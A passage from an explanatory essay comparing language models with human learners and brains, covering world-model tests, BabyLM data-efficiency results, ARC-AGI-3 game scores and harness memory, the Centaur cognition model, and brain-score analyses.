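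This reply shows that the earlier failure isn't a fixed limit of transformers. But the researchers knew that Newton's laws require only two positions and restricted the model to two, which gave it a large hint. They also used the same sun throughout, whereas the stars in the original experiment had different masses. Two positions are not enough when the mass varies, because the same planet's path would curve more sharply around a heavier star.

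The reply also shows that a network can fail a test for Newton's law without being a patchwork of rules. The models with a hundred positions seem to have had a consistent method, Kepler's rather than Newton's. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test can only compare a network with a world model that someone has already proposed.

A network can predict ordinary orbits accurately by fitting ellipses, calculating forces or applying enough local rules. If a second star passed close by, the planet would leave its ellipse, and only calculating forces would still work. Accurate predictions in familiar conditions therefore can't show whether a network has a coherent model, or which one. To find out, researchers have to change the conditions, as with the detours in Manhattan or the tests in unfamiliar games that the next section describes.

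### What people expect after seeing one answer

Most users don't run such tests. They try a model on a few questions and judge from its answers what else it can do. This works fairly well with people, because someone who can solve calculus problems can almost always do arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make these judgements about language models and how often the judgements are correct.

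In an online survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that seemed likely to prompt a change. Mistakes tended to affect people's expectations more than correct answers did. A wrong answer to an easy question made people doubt the model on harder ones, while a right answer to an easy question changed little.

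A more capable model can do worse in practice if its successes lead people to use it for tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do calculus with several variables but, oddly, not with one. Suppose there are 100 questions of each of these three kinds. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. The user then sees the second model succeed at calculus with several variables and gives it all 300 questions, and it gets 100 of them wrong.

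To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight of them with people's expectations. They used a score that rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones:

score for a right answer = b

score for a wrong answer = α × (1 − b)

Here b is the estimated probability that people would assign to a correct answer, and α sets how much wrong answers count, so a larger α represents a more cautious user. With α = 1, the user relies on the model whenever success seems at least 50% likely, and with α = 99, only when it seems at least 99% likely. The researchers scaled the average so that the best possible result is 1.

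GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models for the less cautious user, at 0.569. For the most cautious user it scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model with 7 billion parameters, scored highest, at 0.392. The score for the most cautious user depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. Scores between 0.38 and 0.39 mean that people would have given those questions a little over a 60% chance of success, whichever model they were using.

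The difference between first and last place is therefore only a percentage point or two, and it is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The researchers also estimated people's expectations for these pairs with a small language model trained on the survey, instead of asking people directly. The evidence that better models mislead cautious users more is weak, but the evidence that people were too confident about questions all eight models got wrong is stronger.

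Some of the mistakes would have been hard to foresee. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, correctly worked out a quantity in economics but failed a basic arithmetic question. It also kept track of players changing positions in one football match, then failed an almost identical puzzle. Participants who saw the correct answers became more confident that the model would get the other questions right. The survey used single answers and models from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers expect judgements to change as people gain experience with language models.

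## How much experience people and models need

The network that learned to predict planetary orbits trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, while Kepler had observations of only one. Language models also train on more text than any person could read, and they need far more language than children do. But the best models can now work out an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical player, so how much the difference in experience matters depends on what one measures.

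### Differences in construction

The table compares a brain with a plain language model, meaning one that handles only text and has no tools or files.

| | Brain | Plain language model | How well the contrast holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning signal | Several at once, including surprise, reward and other people's reactions | The next token, then scores for whole answers | Disputed: some theories make prediction the brain's main signal too |
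| Learning rule | Mainly local changes at synapses, the junctions between neurons | Error sent back through the whole network | Disputed: the brain may do something similar |
| Change after training | Synapses change throughout life | Weights stay fixed during use | Weaker if developers keep updating the weights |
| Memory | Several kinds, some of which keep a single event for decades | The weights and the text currently in the prompt | Doesn't hold for systems that save notes and look them up |
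| Feedback loops | Signals run both ways between brain areas | Each token passes through the layers once, in one direction | Weaker for models that write out their reasoning and build on it |
| Body and senses | Sight, hearing, touch and movement | Text only | Doesn't hold for models that process images or sound, or control machines |
| Energy use | About 20 watts | Hundreds of watts for each of many processors | Depends on whether one counts training or a single answer |

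The learning rule is the most disputed entry. Backpropagation gives every weight its own correction, even in the first layer. Nobody has found a way for a synapse to receive such an exact correction from a distant part of the brain. A synapse changes mainly in response to the two neurons it connects, and to chemicals such as dopamine that reach many synapses at once. But the brain has many backward connections, and some neuroscientists think these could carry approximate versions of these corrections.

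The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the game test described below, assumes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a brain uses 20 watts. At that rate, a brain uses about 2,300 kilowatt-hours in 13 years. Olmo 3, the open model from the first section, trained for about 47 days on 1,024 processors before fine-tuning. If each processor drew 700 watts, that would come to about 800,000 kilowatt-hours, or about 350 times what the brain uses. But Olmo 3's developers can copy the finished weights any number of times, while every child has to learn from the beginning.

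### Words heard and words read

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. Spread over 13 years, 100 million words is about 21,000 a day. According to the paper, large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words and still do worse than people on many tests.

For recent models the ratio is larger still. Olmo 3's developers pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. If a token averages 0.7 of a word, as it did for GPT-3, then:

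5.9 trillion tokens × 0.7 ≈ 4.1 trillion words

4.1 trillion words ÷ 100 million words ≈ 41,000

A child who heard 21,000 words a day would need more than half a million years to hear that many. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, gives a ratio of about 100,000.

These ratios compare learners that end up knowing different things. Olmo 3's training text includes program code, advanced mathematics and facts about thousands of subjects that no teenager has studied, and a model could probably learn English grammar from a small part of it. For a fairer comparison, researchers have to measure how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child hears.

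The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits how much text entrants can use to train a model. The "Strict" track allows fewer than 100 million words, and the "Strict-Small" track fewer than 10 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the competition's two aims as finding cheaper ways to train models and learning something about how children acquire language. The limits matter for the second aim because a model that has processed a thousand times as much text as a child is a poor stand-in for one.

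Many of the tests measure grammar with pairs of sentences such as "The cats near the door are asleep" and "The cats near the door is asleep". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The winners of the first challenge used LTG-BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Their models did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. A network that starts with random weights can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

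The tests cover much less than a child can do with language. Choosing the better of two sentences is easier than holding a conversation or following a story, and a model can do it without knowing what the words refer to. Small models also usually train on the same text many times, while a child rarely hears the same day's talk twice. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computation tended to score higher, so part of their success came from extra processing of the same words. For 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes over the text, which still lets a model in the larger track process a billion words.

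Many entrants to the first round tried giving their models simple text first and harder text later, much as adults speak simply to small children. This mostly made little difference. Either simplified speech matters less to children than people might think, or it helps them in a way that text alone can't reproduce.

### What else a child has to go on

Counting words leaves out most of a child's experience. If the eyes send the brain a million bytes a second (estimates vary widely), a child who is awake for 11 hours a day would receive about 58 trillion bytes by the age of four. Olmo 3's pretraining text comes to less than half as much, about 24 trillion bytes at four bytes per token.

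This is a good reply for word meanings, since a child who sees a dog while hearing "dog" has a much easier problem than a network that has only text. It is weaker for grammar, because most of what the eyes take in changes little from one second to the next, and hardly any of it shows where an auxiliary verb goes in a question. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be essential. Attempts to give small models the same advantage have been disappointing so far. BabyLM added a track for models trained on both text and images, and in 2024 no entry in it beat the organisers' own baseline models. This result may reflect the limits of current ways of combining text and images more than it reflects how children learn.

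Other people also respond to what a child says. A child who says "goed" may hear "went" in the reply, and one who points at something will often hear its name. A passive learner has to wait for the right example. In laboratory studies, babies learned to distinguish foreign speech sounds when they heard a live speaker but not when they heard a recording. Social response is therefore a strong candidate for part of the explanation, though nobody can yet say how much it reduces the number of words a child needs. But in some communities adults rarely speak directly to babies, and children there also learn to talk. BabyLM has since added a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one, which lets researchers test the idea on models.

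Evolution is another explanation. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped the brains children are born with, while a language model starts with random weights. This is probably the most important of the three replies, because chimpanzees that grow up among people also have sights, sounds and company, but they don't learn to speak. Still, evolution can't have supplied the content. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. That is far too little to specify trillions of synapses one by one, and the vocabulary of English is much too recent to be in it. Children must therefore inherit mainly a good way of learning. The closest counterpart in a model is its architecture and training procedure, which the results from BabyLM suggest engineers can improve a great deal.

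One could also compare pretraining with evolution and childhood together, since pretraining produces a system that is ready to learn new things. The comparison between a model and a person would then begin after pretraining, with a task new to both. Games with unknown rules allow this comparison because researchers can count every move.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 such games described in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing explains the rules or the goal. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

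The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game unlike existing ones. Players need only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, things can fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones add new rules or combine old ones.

ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private. It tests commercial models on 55 of these, the "semi-private" set, and reserves the rest for its competition. The 25 public games are deliberately easier.

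A program that tries enough moves will eventually finish some levels without understanding them. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, showed this on six games from an early preview. Their program did no learning. It kept a map of the states it had reached and explored systematically from there. It typically solved 30 of the 52 levels, far more than agents built on the leading language models of the time. ARC Prize therefore scores each level by the number of actions it took:

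level score = (actions a typical successful person needs ÷ actions the model needs)²

If people need 10 actions to finish a level and the model needs 20, the model scores 25% on that level. With 50 actions it scores 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt after that. A model can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 20%.

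### What "solvable by people" means

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, a figure that is partly a result of how the foundation chose them. It tested more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco and had about ten of them try each game. It kept a game only if at least two people finished it, and otherwise revised or dropped it. The 100% therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game.

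ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports how people did on the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but 12 of the 14 who tried another didn't. People completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. Many of the other attempts got most of the way. Of the 12 people who didn't finish the harder game, four completed eight of its nine levels.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI applies the scoring rule to the same records and estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in making people look less impressive, but its estimate fits the completion figures. Some testers may also have given up early, because they received $5 for each game they finished and could move on to an easier one, though ARC Prize left out the clearest cases of this. A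 score of 100% means finishing every level about as efficiently as the typical person who managed to finish it, so it is a good deal better than average human play.

### Six months of scores

At the launch, the best language model scored half of one per cent. These are the leading results on the semi-private games since then:

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
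| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's own | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that this model also completed five public games that no model had beaten. When it published the results for Astra, OpenAI's newest model, ARC Prize described both of them as the best to date.

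The scoring rule exaggerates the rise, just as exact-match scoring exaggerated jumps in arithmetic. A model gets very little credit for completing easy levels slowly. Suppose one model finishes every level but takes four times as many actions as people do, and its successor takes only one and a half times as many. The score rises from about 6% to 44%.

This can't account for most of the change, however, because the early models seldom got beyond the first levels. A model that has worked out the rules of a game usually plays about as efficiently as people do, while one that hasn't worked them out makes no progress. A modest improvement in discovering rules could therefore produce a large rise in the score. ARC Prize had expected a different pattern, in which models would first learn to finish the games with many more actions than people.

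### What the harness lets a model remember

The two scores for Astra come from the same model and the same games. They differ because of the harness, the software between the model and the game, which determined what the model could remember from one move to the next.

A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only its visible replies, which can include notes, and loses the private reasoning that led to them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was working out the game again at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 grids. Most games take far more than 40 moves, so the model could no longer see how the game had begun.

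OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's second harness for Astra, the Provider Adapter, uses the same two features. The scores depend much less on how hard the model is set to think than on which harness it uses:

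| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. If "none" means that the model does no private reasoning, the adapter has no reasoning to keep, and its gain at that setting must come mainly from how it handles the record of the game. ARC Prize doesn't explain this result, or why low effort does worse than none in the standard harness.

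Both a better model and a better memory were necessary to solve the games. The adapter contains no rules or strategies for them, and with similar settings GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public set. Astra scored 62.7% when it had to decide what to write down before everything else disappeared, and 99.9% when it could build on its earlier reasoning. The second condition is closer to that of a human player, but the first is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same simple interface.

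A harness can also contain a lot of human help. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that researchers at Duke University developed using a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The design evidently drew on people's knowledge of the first kind of game. Anyone can submit such systems' results on the public games to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where one system has a reported score of 100%. ARC Prize doesn't treat these results as evidence of general ability.

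François Chollet, who designed the test, accepts settings like OpenAI's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguishes harnesses made for the benchmark from general features that any customer can use. He acknowledges that settings may then differ between companies, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

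The format of the games may also have held models back. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five public games with short strings of text in place of the coloured grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the semi-private set in March, completed every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps they needed. The copies weren't exact, since some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout, and the semi-private games are harder than the public ones. The model may also have done better partly because short strings take up much less room than grids, so more of its history fit in its context. Still, the result suggests that even in March, discovering rules was less of an obstacle than the scores implied.

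### How people and models play

In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it already excludes those who got stuck. But people had little reason to save actions, because pressing a key is easy and trying something is often quicker than thinking it through. Action counts measure how much experience of the game a player needs, but not how much thinking goes into each move, and a model can do a great deal of computation between moves.

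ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus, while Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game.

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) studied how the players reach their solutions. They asked people to think aloud while playing the 25 public games, and analysed 144 games completed by 64 players. They compared these with 119 games completed by language models in three harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3. The developers of these harnesses had published the models' reasoning.

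People described a rule loosely in 50% of their games, compared with 14% for the models. One player said that an enemy follows the player's path, and planned a detour to lead it away, without working out how far behind it stays. A Claude model playing the same game recorded an enemy's route as five row numbers and noted that a round trip takes eight moves. Astra's notes, which ARC Prize examined separately, are even more compressed, using a shorthand it invented, similar to algebra, for objects, controls and plans.

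People and models also explored differently. Of the actions they took at least partly to gain information, 41% of people's and 11% of the models' were attempts to see what would happen, with no particular idea in mind. Both groups tested a definite idea in about 49% of such actions. People also took longer to recognise a rule. They first showed that they understood it an average of 91 actions after it first affected the game, compared with 24 for the models.

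Some of these differences may come from how Liu and colleagues collected the evidence. The models' records include code and written notes, which tend to be precise, while people talking as they play leave much unsaid. Someone may understand a rule long before mentioning it. The researchers had also told the players that detailed comments mattered more than speed, which could have led them to take more actions. The study included only completed games, so the results don't show how either group fails. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the labelling, although people found few errors in the samples they checked.

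People and models both compared the games with things they already knew, even though the games were designed to need no earlier knowledge. They did this in 26% of the people's games and 22% of the models'. One person took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. One model compared a game to peg solitaire.

### Learning the game or the kind of game

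Earlier experience makes the rise in scores harder to interpret. The private games are new to every model, but the format has been public since ARC Prize released a preview in 2025. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The model would then need few actions in a new game because it had already practiced so much.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports signs of this in the two earlier versions of the test, which used still grids. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC code for matching numbers to colours, although nobody had told it the code or named the test. Its training must have included many puzzles of that kind.

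The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is less direct. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, and describes its results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common rules, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having trained on similar games, but they don't prove that it did, and Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. It is also unclear whether Astra trained on similar games.

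People have usually practised too, since many grew up with video games, but the amount of practice differs, as it did with language. Astra's result shows that a model can now learn a new game of this kind from less experience of that game than most people need. It doesn't show how much earlier experience made this possible, and only OpenAI can estimate that.

Krakauer and colleagues, who define intelligence by efficiency, would want to know about that earlier experience. But the speed of the rise makes it hard to treat a gap on such a test as a fixed limit of language models. In December 2025, Rudakov and colleagues correctly wrote that the best models could not solve these games reliably. Nine months later a model solved nearly all of them, within the efficiency limit that ARC Prize had expected to keep people ahead. A low score shows what one model could do in one harness at one time. A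 critic who argues that the limit is permanent has to say which part of the design causes it. Some of the most likely candidates, such as poor memory between moves, turned out to be settings that a company could change.

The gap in language has lasted longer, perhaps partly because text has been cheap for the companies that train the largest models. They have had little need to make models learn from as few words as a child does. The BabyLM results suggest that at least the gap in grammar would shrink if they tried to use less text.

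ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are small and have definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Liu and colleagues propose harder tests, with hidden causes, delayed effects and rules that contradict everyday expectations. They also suggest worlds too complicated to record in full detail, where a player would have to rely on rough descriptions. People already use such descriptions far more often than models do.

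## Whether models work like brains

A person and a language model can both work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but this doesn't show that they do it in the same way. When people say that a model works like a brain, they may mean that it behaves like a person, that it represents information in a similar way, or that it goes through the same steps. These claims need different evidence:

| Kind of likeness | What has to match | Typical test |
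|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Answers, choices and mistakes | Predict what people will do |
| Similar representations | The information inside and its arrangement | Predict brain recordings from the model's internal activity |
| Same computation | The steps that lead to the answer | Change or switch off parts and see what happens |

The sum 36 + 59 from an earlier section shows that a model and a person can be alike in behaviour, representations and computation to different degrees. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a schoolchild give the same answer, and their representations overlap a little because both have memorised 6 + 9. But as far as researchers can tell, only the child carries a one, so they compute the answer differently.

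### Centaur and ten million human choices

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, then in the final paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. Each record is a text that describes the task and lists what a participant saw and chose. Fine-tuning raised the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choices, much as pretraining raises the probability of the next token.

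Psychologists usually write a separate model for each kind of task, often a few equations describing how people learn from rewards or weigh risks. Centaur predicted people's responses better than the existing models in 159 of the 160 experiments. The figure comes from *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a preprint by critics who dispute what the result means for psychology.

Centaur can also act as a participant, making every choice itself. In an experiment called the two-step task, a first choice usually leads to one second stage but occasionally to another. People who plan consider whether a reward followed the usual route or the rare one, while people who act from habit repeat any first choice that led to a reward. Participants range from pure planning to pure habit, with two peaks in the distribution. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critical study, notes that the sessions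 Centaur generated for its developers had a similar distribution. Generating a session is harder than predicting the next choice from a real person's record, because the model has no human choices to continue.

Researchers could try out experiments on a reliable simulated participant before recruiting anyone, which is why Musslick (2025) compares the idea with AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures. But they would mostly want to use a simulated participant for new experiments, and critics soon found tasks on which Centaur didn't behave like a person.

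Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur's short-term memory. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. In a reaction-time test, a prompt could make it respond in 1 millisecond. That time is presumably a number Centaur wrote rather than a measured speed, so it shows only that Centaur doesn't keep to human limits when it imitates a person.

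The memory result follows from the model's design. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out that Centaur has no equivalent of the human limit of three or four items held in mind, or of the way human memories fade and interfere with one another. As long as the digits fit in the prompt, an attention head can look up any of them.

A team at Zhejiang University in China removed or changed the instructions in some of the prompts. People told to always give the same answer can do so, but Centaur often kept giving the answers that participants had given under the original instructions. It may have relied on other patterns in the text, such as the participant's earlier choices. One researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* recommends testing such models on tasks that need the same knowledge but were not used in training. Centaur's developers had not answered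 Live Science's questions about the findings when it published the article.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought. Centaur would probably fit any data with enough regularity, including data that no human had produced, so a good fit to human choices is weak evidence of how people make them. The paper calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

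The developers' best defence of Centaur is that it can be useful even if it doesn't think like a person. In one experiment, people chose between two options that experts of differing reliability had rated. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the hypothesis that people switch between two rules, either following the more reliable expert or counting the positive ratings. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this strategy didn't. These cases suggested that people don't switch so strictly, and a weighted average of the two rules predicted choices as well as Centaur did. Psychologists can understand and test this short rule. Centaur provided an estimate of how much of people's behaviour was predictable, while the explanation came from DeepSeek-R1's hypothesis and the researchers' revision of it.

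### How a brain score is computed

Researchers compare representations in models and brains using brain scores, which measure how well a model's internal activity predicts recordings of human brains. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used fMRI scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. fMRI measures blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after a part of the brain becomes active. The scanner took one image every two seconds.

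The researchers first gave the same text to multilingual BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and recorded 768 numbers for each word at each layer. They adjusted the timing of these numbers to allow for the slow response of the blood. Then they used eight of the story's nine parts to find the best weights for predicting each of 416 brain regions:

predicted activity = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + w₇₆₈ × a₇₆₈

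Here each a is one of the model's numbers and each w is a weight. The method, ridge regression, penalises large weights so that the formula doesn't fit random noise. Finally, the researchers applied the formula to the ninth part, which they had held back:

brain score = correlation between predicted and recorded activity

They repeated this with each part held back in turn and averaged the results. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score near zero means the model's activity doesn't help with prediction.

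The scores are small. When Yang and colleagues averaged them over large networks of brain regions, the best layers scored between 0.016 and 0.038, depending on the network. A score of 0.038 accounts for about 0.14% of the variation in the signal. Scores are higher in single regions that respond strongly to speech. *Long-range and hierarchical language predictions in brains and algorithms* (2021) reports a maximum of 0.23, in a part of the temporal lobe.

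Much of the signal is noise that no model could predict, so many researchers divide the score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score possible:

normalised score = correlation ÷ noise ceiling

By this kind of estimate, the 0.23 is 60% of what any model could explain, so the ceiling is roughly 0.38. A model reported to explain nearly all the "explainable" activity can therefore still miss most of what the scanner recorded.

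### The case for likeness and some simpler explanations

*The neural architecture of language* (2021) was one of two studies that did much to make the case that language models resemble brains. In it, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. According to *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), the largest version of GPT-2 scored highest and accounted for 100% of the explainable variation in one set.

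In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes placed directly on the brain while people listened to a podcast. They argued that the brain, like GPT-2, continually predicts the next word. According to Yang and colleagues, GPT-2's activity predicted the signal at more electrodes than GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. But GloVe also predicted the signal at many electrodes, including some in the classical language regions, so part of the match doesn't depend on context.

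Models with random weights, which had learned nothing, also predicted brain activity well. Some researchers took this to mean that the transformer design is itself brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three sets of recordings for *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found a simpler explanation. In the scans of people reading short passages, a sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for everything the untrained models could predict. Those two features, plus the meanings of individual words, accounted for most of what the trained models could predict.

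The choice of test sentences had also inflated the scores. Brain recordings drift slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar signals whatever their meaning. If one sentence is in the training set and its neighbour is in the test set, a program can score well using only the fact that they are neighbours. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by holding back whole parts of the story for testing.

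*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) offers evidence that the match between models and brains reflects more than sentence length. Parra compared 19 text models with scans of six people reading 243 sentences, and the best normalised score was 0.65. Three models of similar design trained on proteins instead of text showed no match, so the design alone isn't enough. Removing the models' information about word order lowered scores by up to 0.4, which could mean that sentence structure matters. But for many of these models, Parra averaged the activity over all the words in a sentence, and an average of position codes also carries information about the sentence's length. The result therefore doesn't fully rule out length as the explanation.

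Yang and colleagues found that the match holds across three languages. In each, the model predicted activity in many of the same brain regions, including structures below the cortex. They tested several explanations of the match and found little support for them.

If models and brains processed language in the same order, a model's early layers would best predict activity in the brain regions that handle sound, and its later layers would best predict activity in the regions that handle meaning. The researchers found no such progression that held across languages. For most pairs of layers, both layers predicted most regions about equally well, even though the layers' own activity differed. GPT-2 gave similar results on the English recordings. Mistral, a newer model, showed larger differences between layers in some regions, but no simple progression either.

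They also measured two quantities that might explain why some layers score higher than others. The first was surprisal, which is calculated like the loss and measures how well a layer can predict the words; it fell from layer to layer. The second was the number of independent dimensions a layer's activity effectively uses, which measures how far the model compresses information. This peaked at the tenth of the twelve layers. The brain scores followed neither pattern.

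Context contributed less than one might expect. FastText, another method that ignores context, predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT. BERT's final layer added information that the context-free input lacked, but only in 46 regions. The experiment may have underestimated the effect of context because the model received one sentence at a time and *The Little Prince* is a simple story. Scans taken every two seconds could also miss fast predictions in the brain. Yang and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect information about words that stays available from layer to layer. Models and brains could share this information because both learn from language, even if they process it differently.

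Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, is even more sceptical. He reanalysed three sets of brain recordings and compared real model activity with deliberately meaningless controls, such as random numbers that drift as slowly as the real activity, or the model's own activity shifted in time. To count as aligned, a model had to beat these controls, reproduce the similarities between one brain and another, lose accuracy selectively when Jia removed a particular mechanism, and come reasonably close to the accuracy ceiling. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of these tests, and Jia concludes that the controls account for every apparent match.

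The tests can give a positive result. When Jia treated one brain recording as a model, it passed the comparison of similarities on one set of recordings. But on another set, brain recordings from different people also failed the comparison. Only 35 of 414 model predictions correlated positively with the recordings, far fewer than Yang and colleagues' results would suggest, so the model activity he used may have been unusually poor at prediction. Jia doesn't claim that language models can never align with brains, and his reanalysis supports the need for strict controls more strongly than it supports the absence of any match.

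### Switching off the most brain-like heads

Even a genuine match doesn't show that the model uses the matching activity to produce its answers. Pinier and colleagues, whose work on function-vector heads was discussed earlier, tested this by finding the attention heads that best matched the brain and switching them off.

The human data came from an experiment in which people completed patterns of icons. After AAABAAA, for example, the right answer is B. The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) each time a person's eyes settled on an icon. For each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight patterns, they measured how much the brain signals differed and how much a head's outputs differed when the model solved text versions of the same patterns. A head got a high brain score if the pairs with the most different brain signals also had the most different outputs. This kind of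 brain score compares how much the patterns differ from one another and needs no fitted weights.

Pinier and colleagues then switched off heads in 17 models, starting with the highest-ranked, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing equally many heads at random:

| Heads removed | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
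| Function-vector heads, which identify the task | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept heads, which represent the pattern in the same way across languages and formats | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Heads most like the brain recordings | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing the brain-like heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so they do contribute something. But a head's brain score was almost useless for predicting its effect on the answer, with an average correlation of 0.017 between the two.

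Some of the brain-like heads attend mainly to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. The researchers call such heads novelty heads. In every model, these heads attended to roughly the same symbols that people looked at, yet removing them usually did less damage than removing random heads. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%.

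A head's attention shares always add up to one, so it has to attend to something even if later layers make little use of its output. This helps explain how a head can have a human-looking pattern of attention and still do little, but not why it attends to the odd symbol. In five of the eight patterns, the odd symbol is also the right answer, and most of the agreement with people's gaze came from those five. So people and novelty heads may be attending to the answer or just to the symbol that stands out.

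The study used a single average of brain signals from the front of the head, which may reflect where people looked and how hard a pattern was as much as how they solved it. Signals from other parts of the brain might identify attention heads that matter more to the model's answers. Other attention heads may also have taken over some of the work of the ones the researchers removed. Still, the experiment shows that parts of a model can resemble a brain recording yet matter little to its answers.

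### Training a model away from the brain

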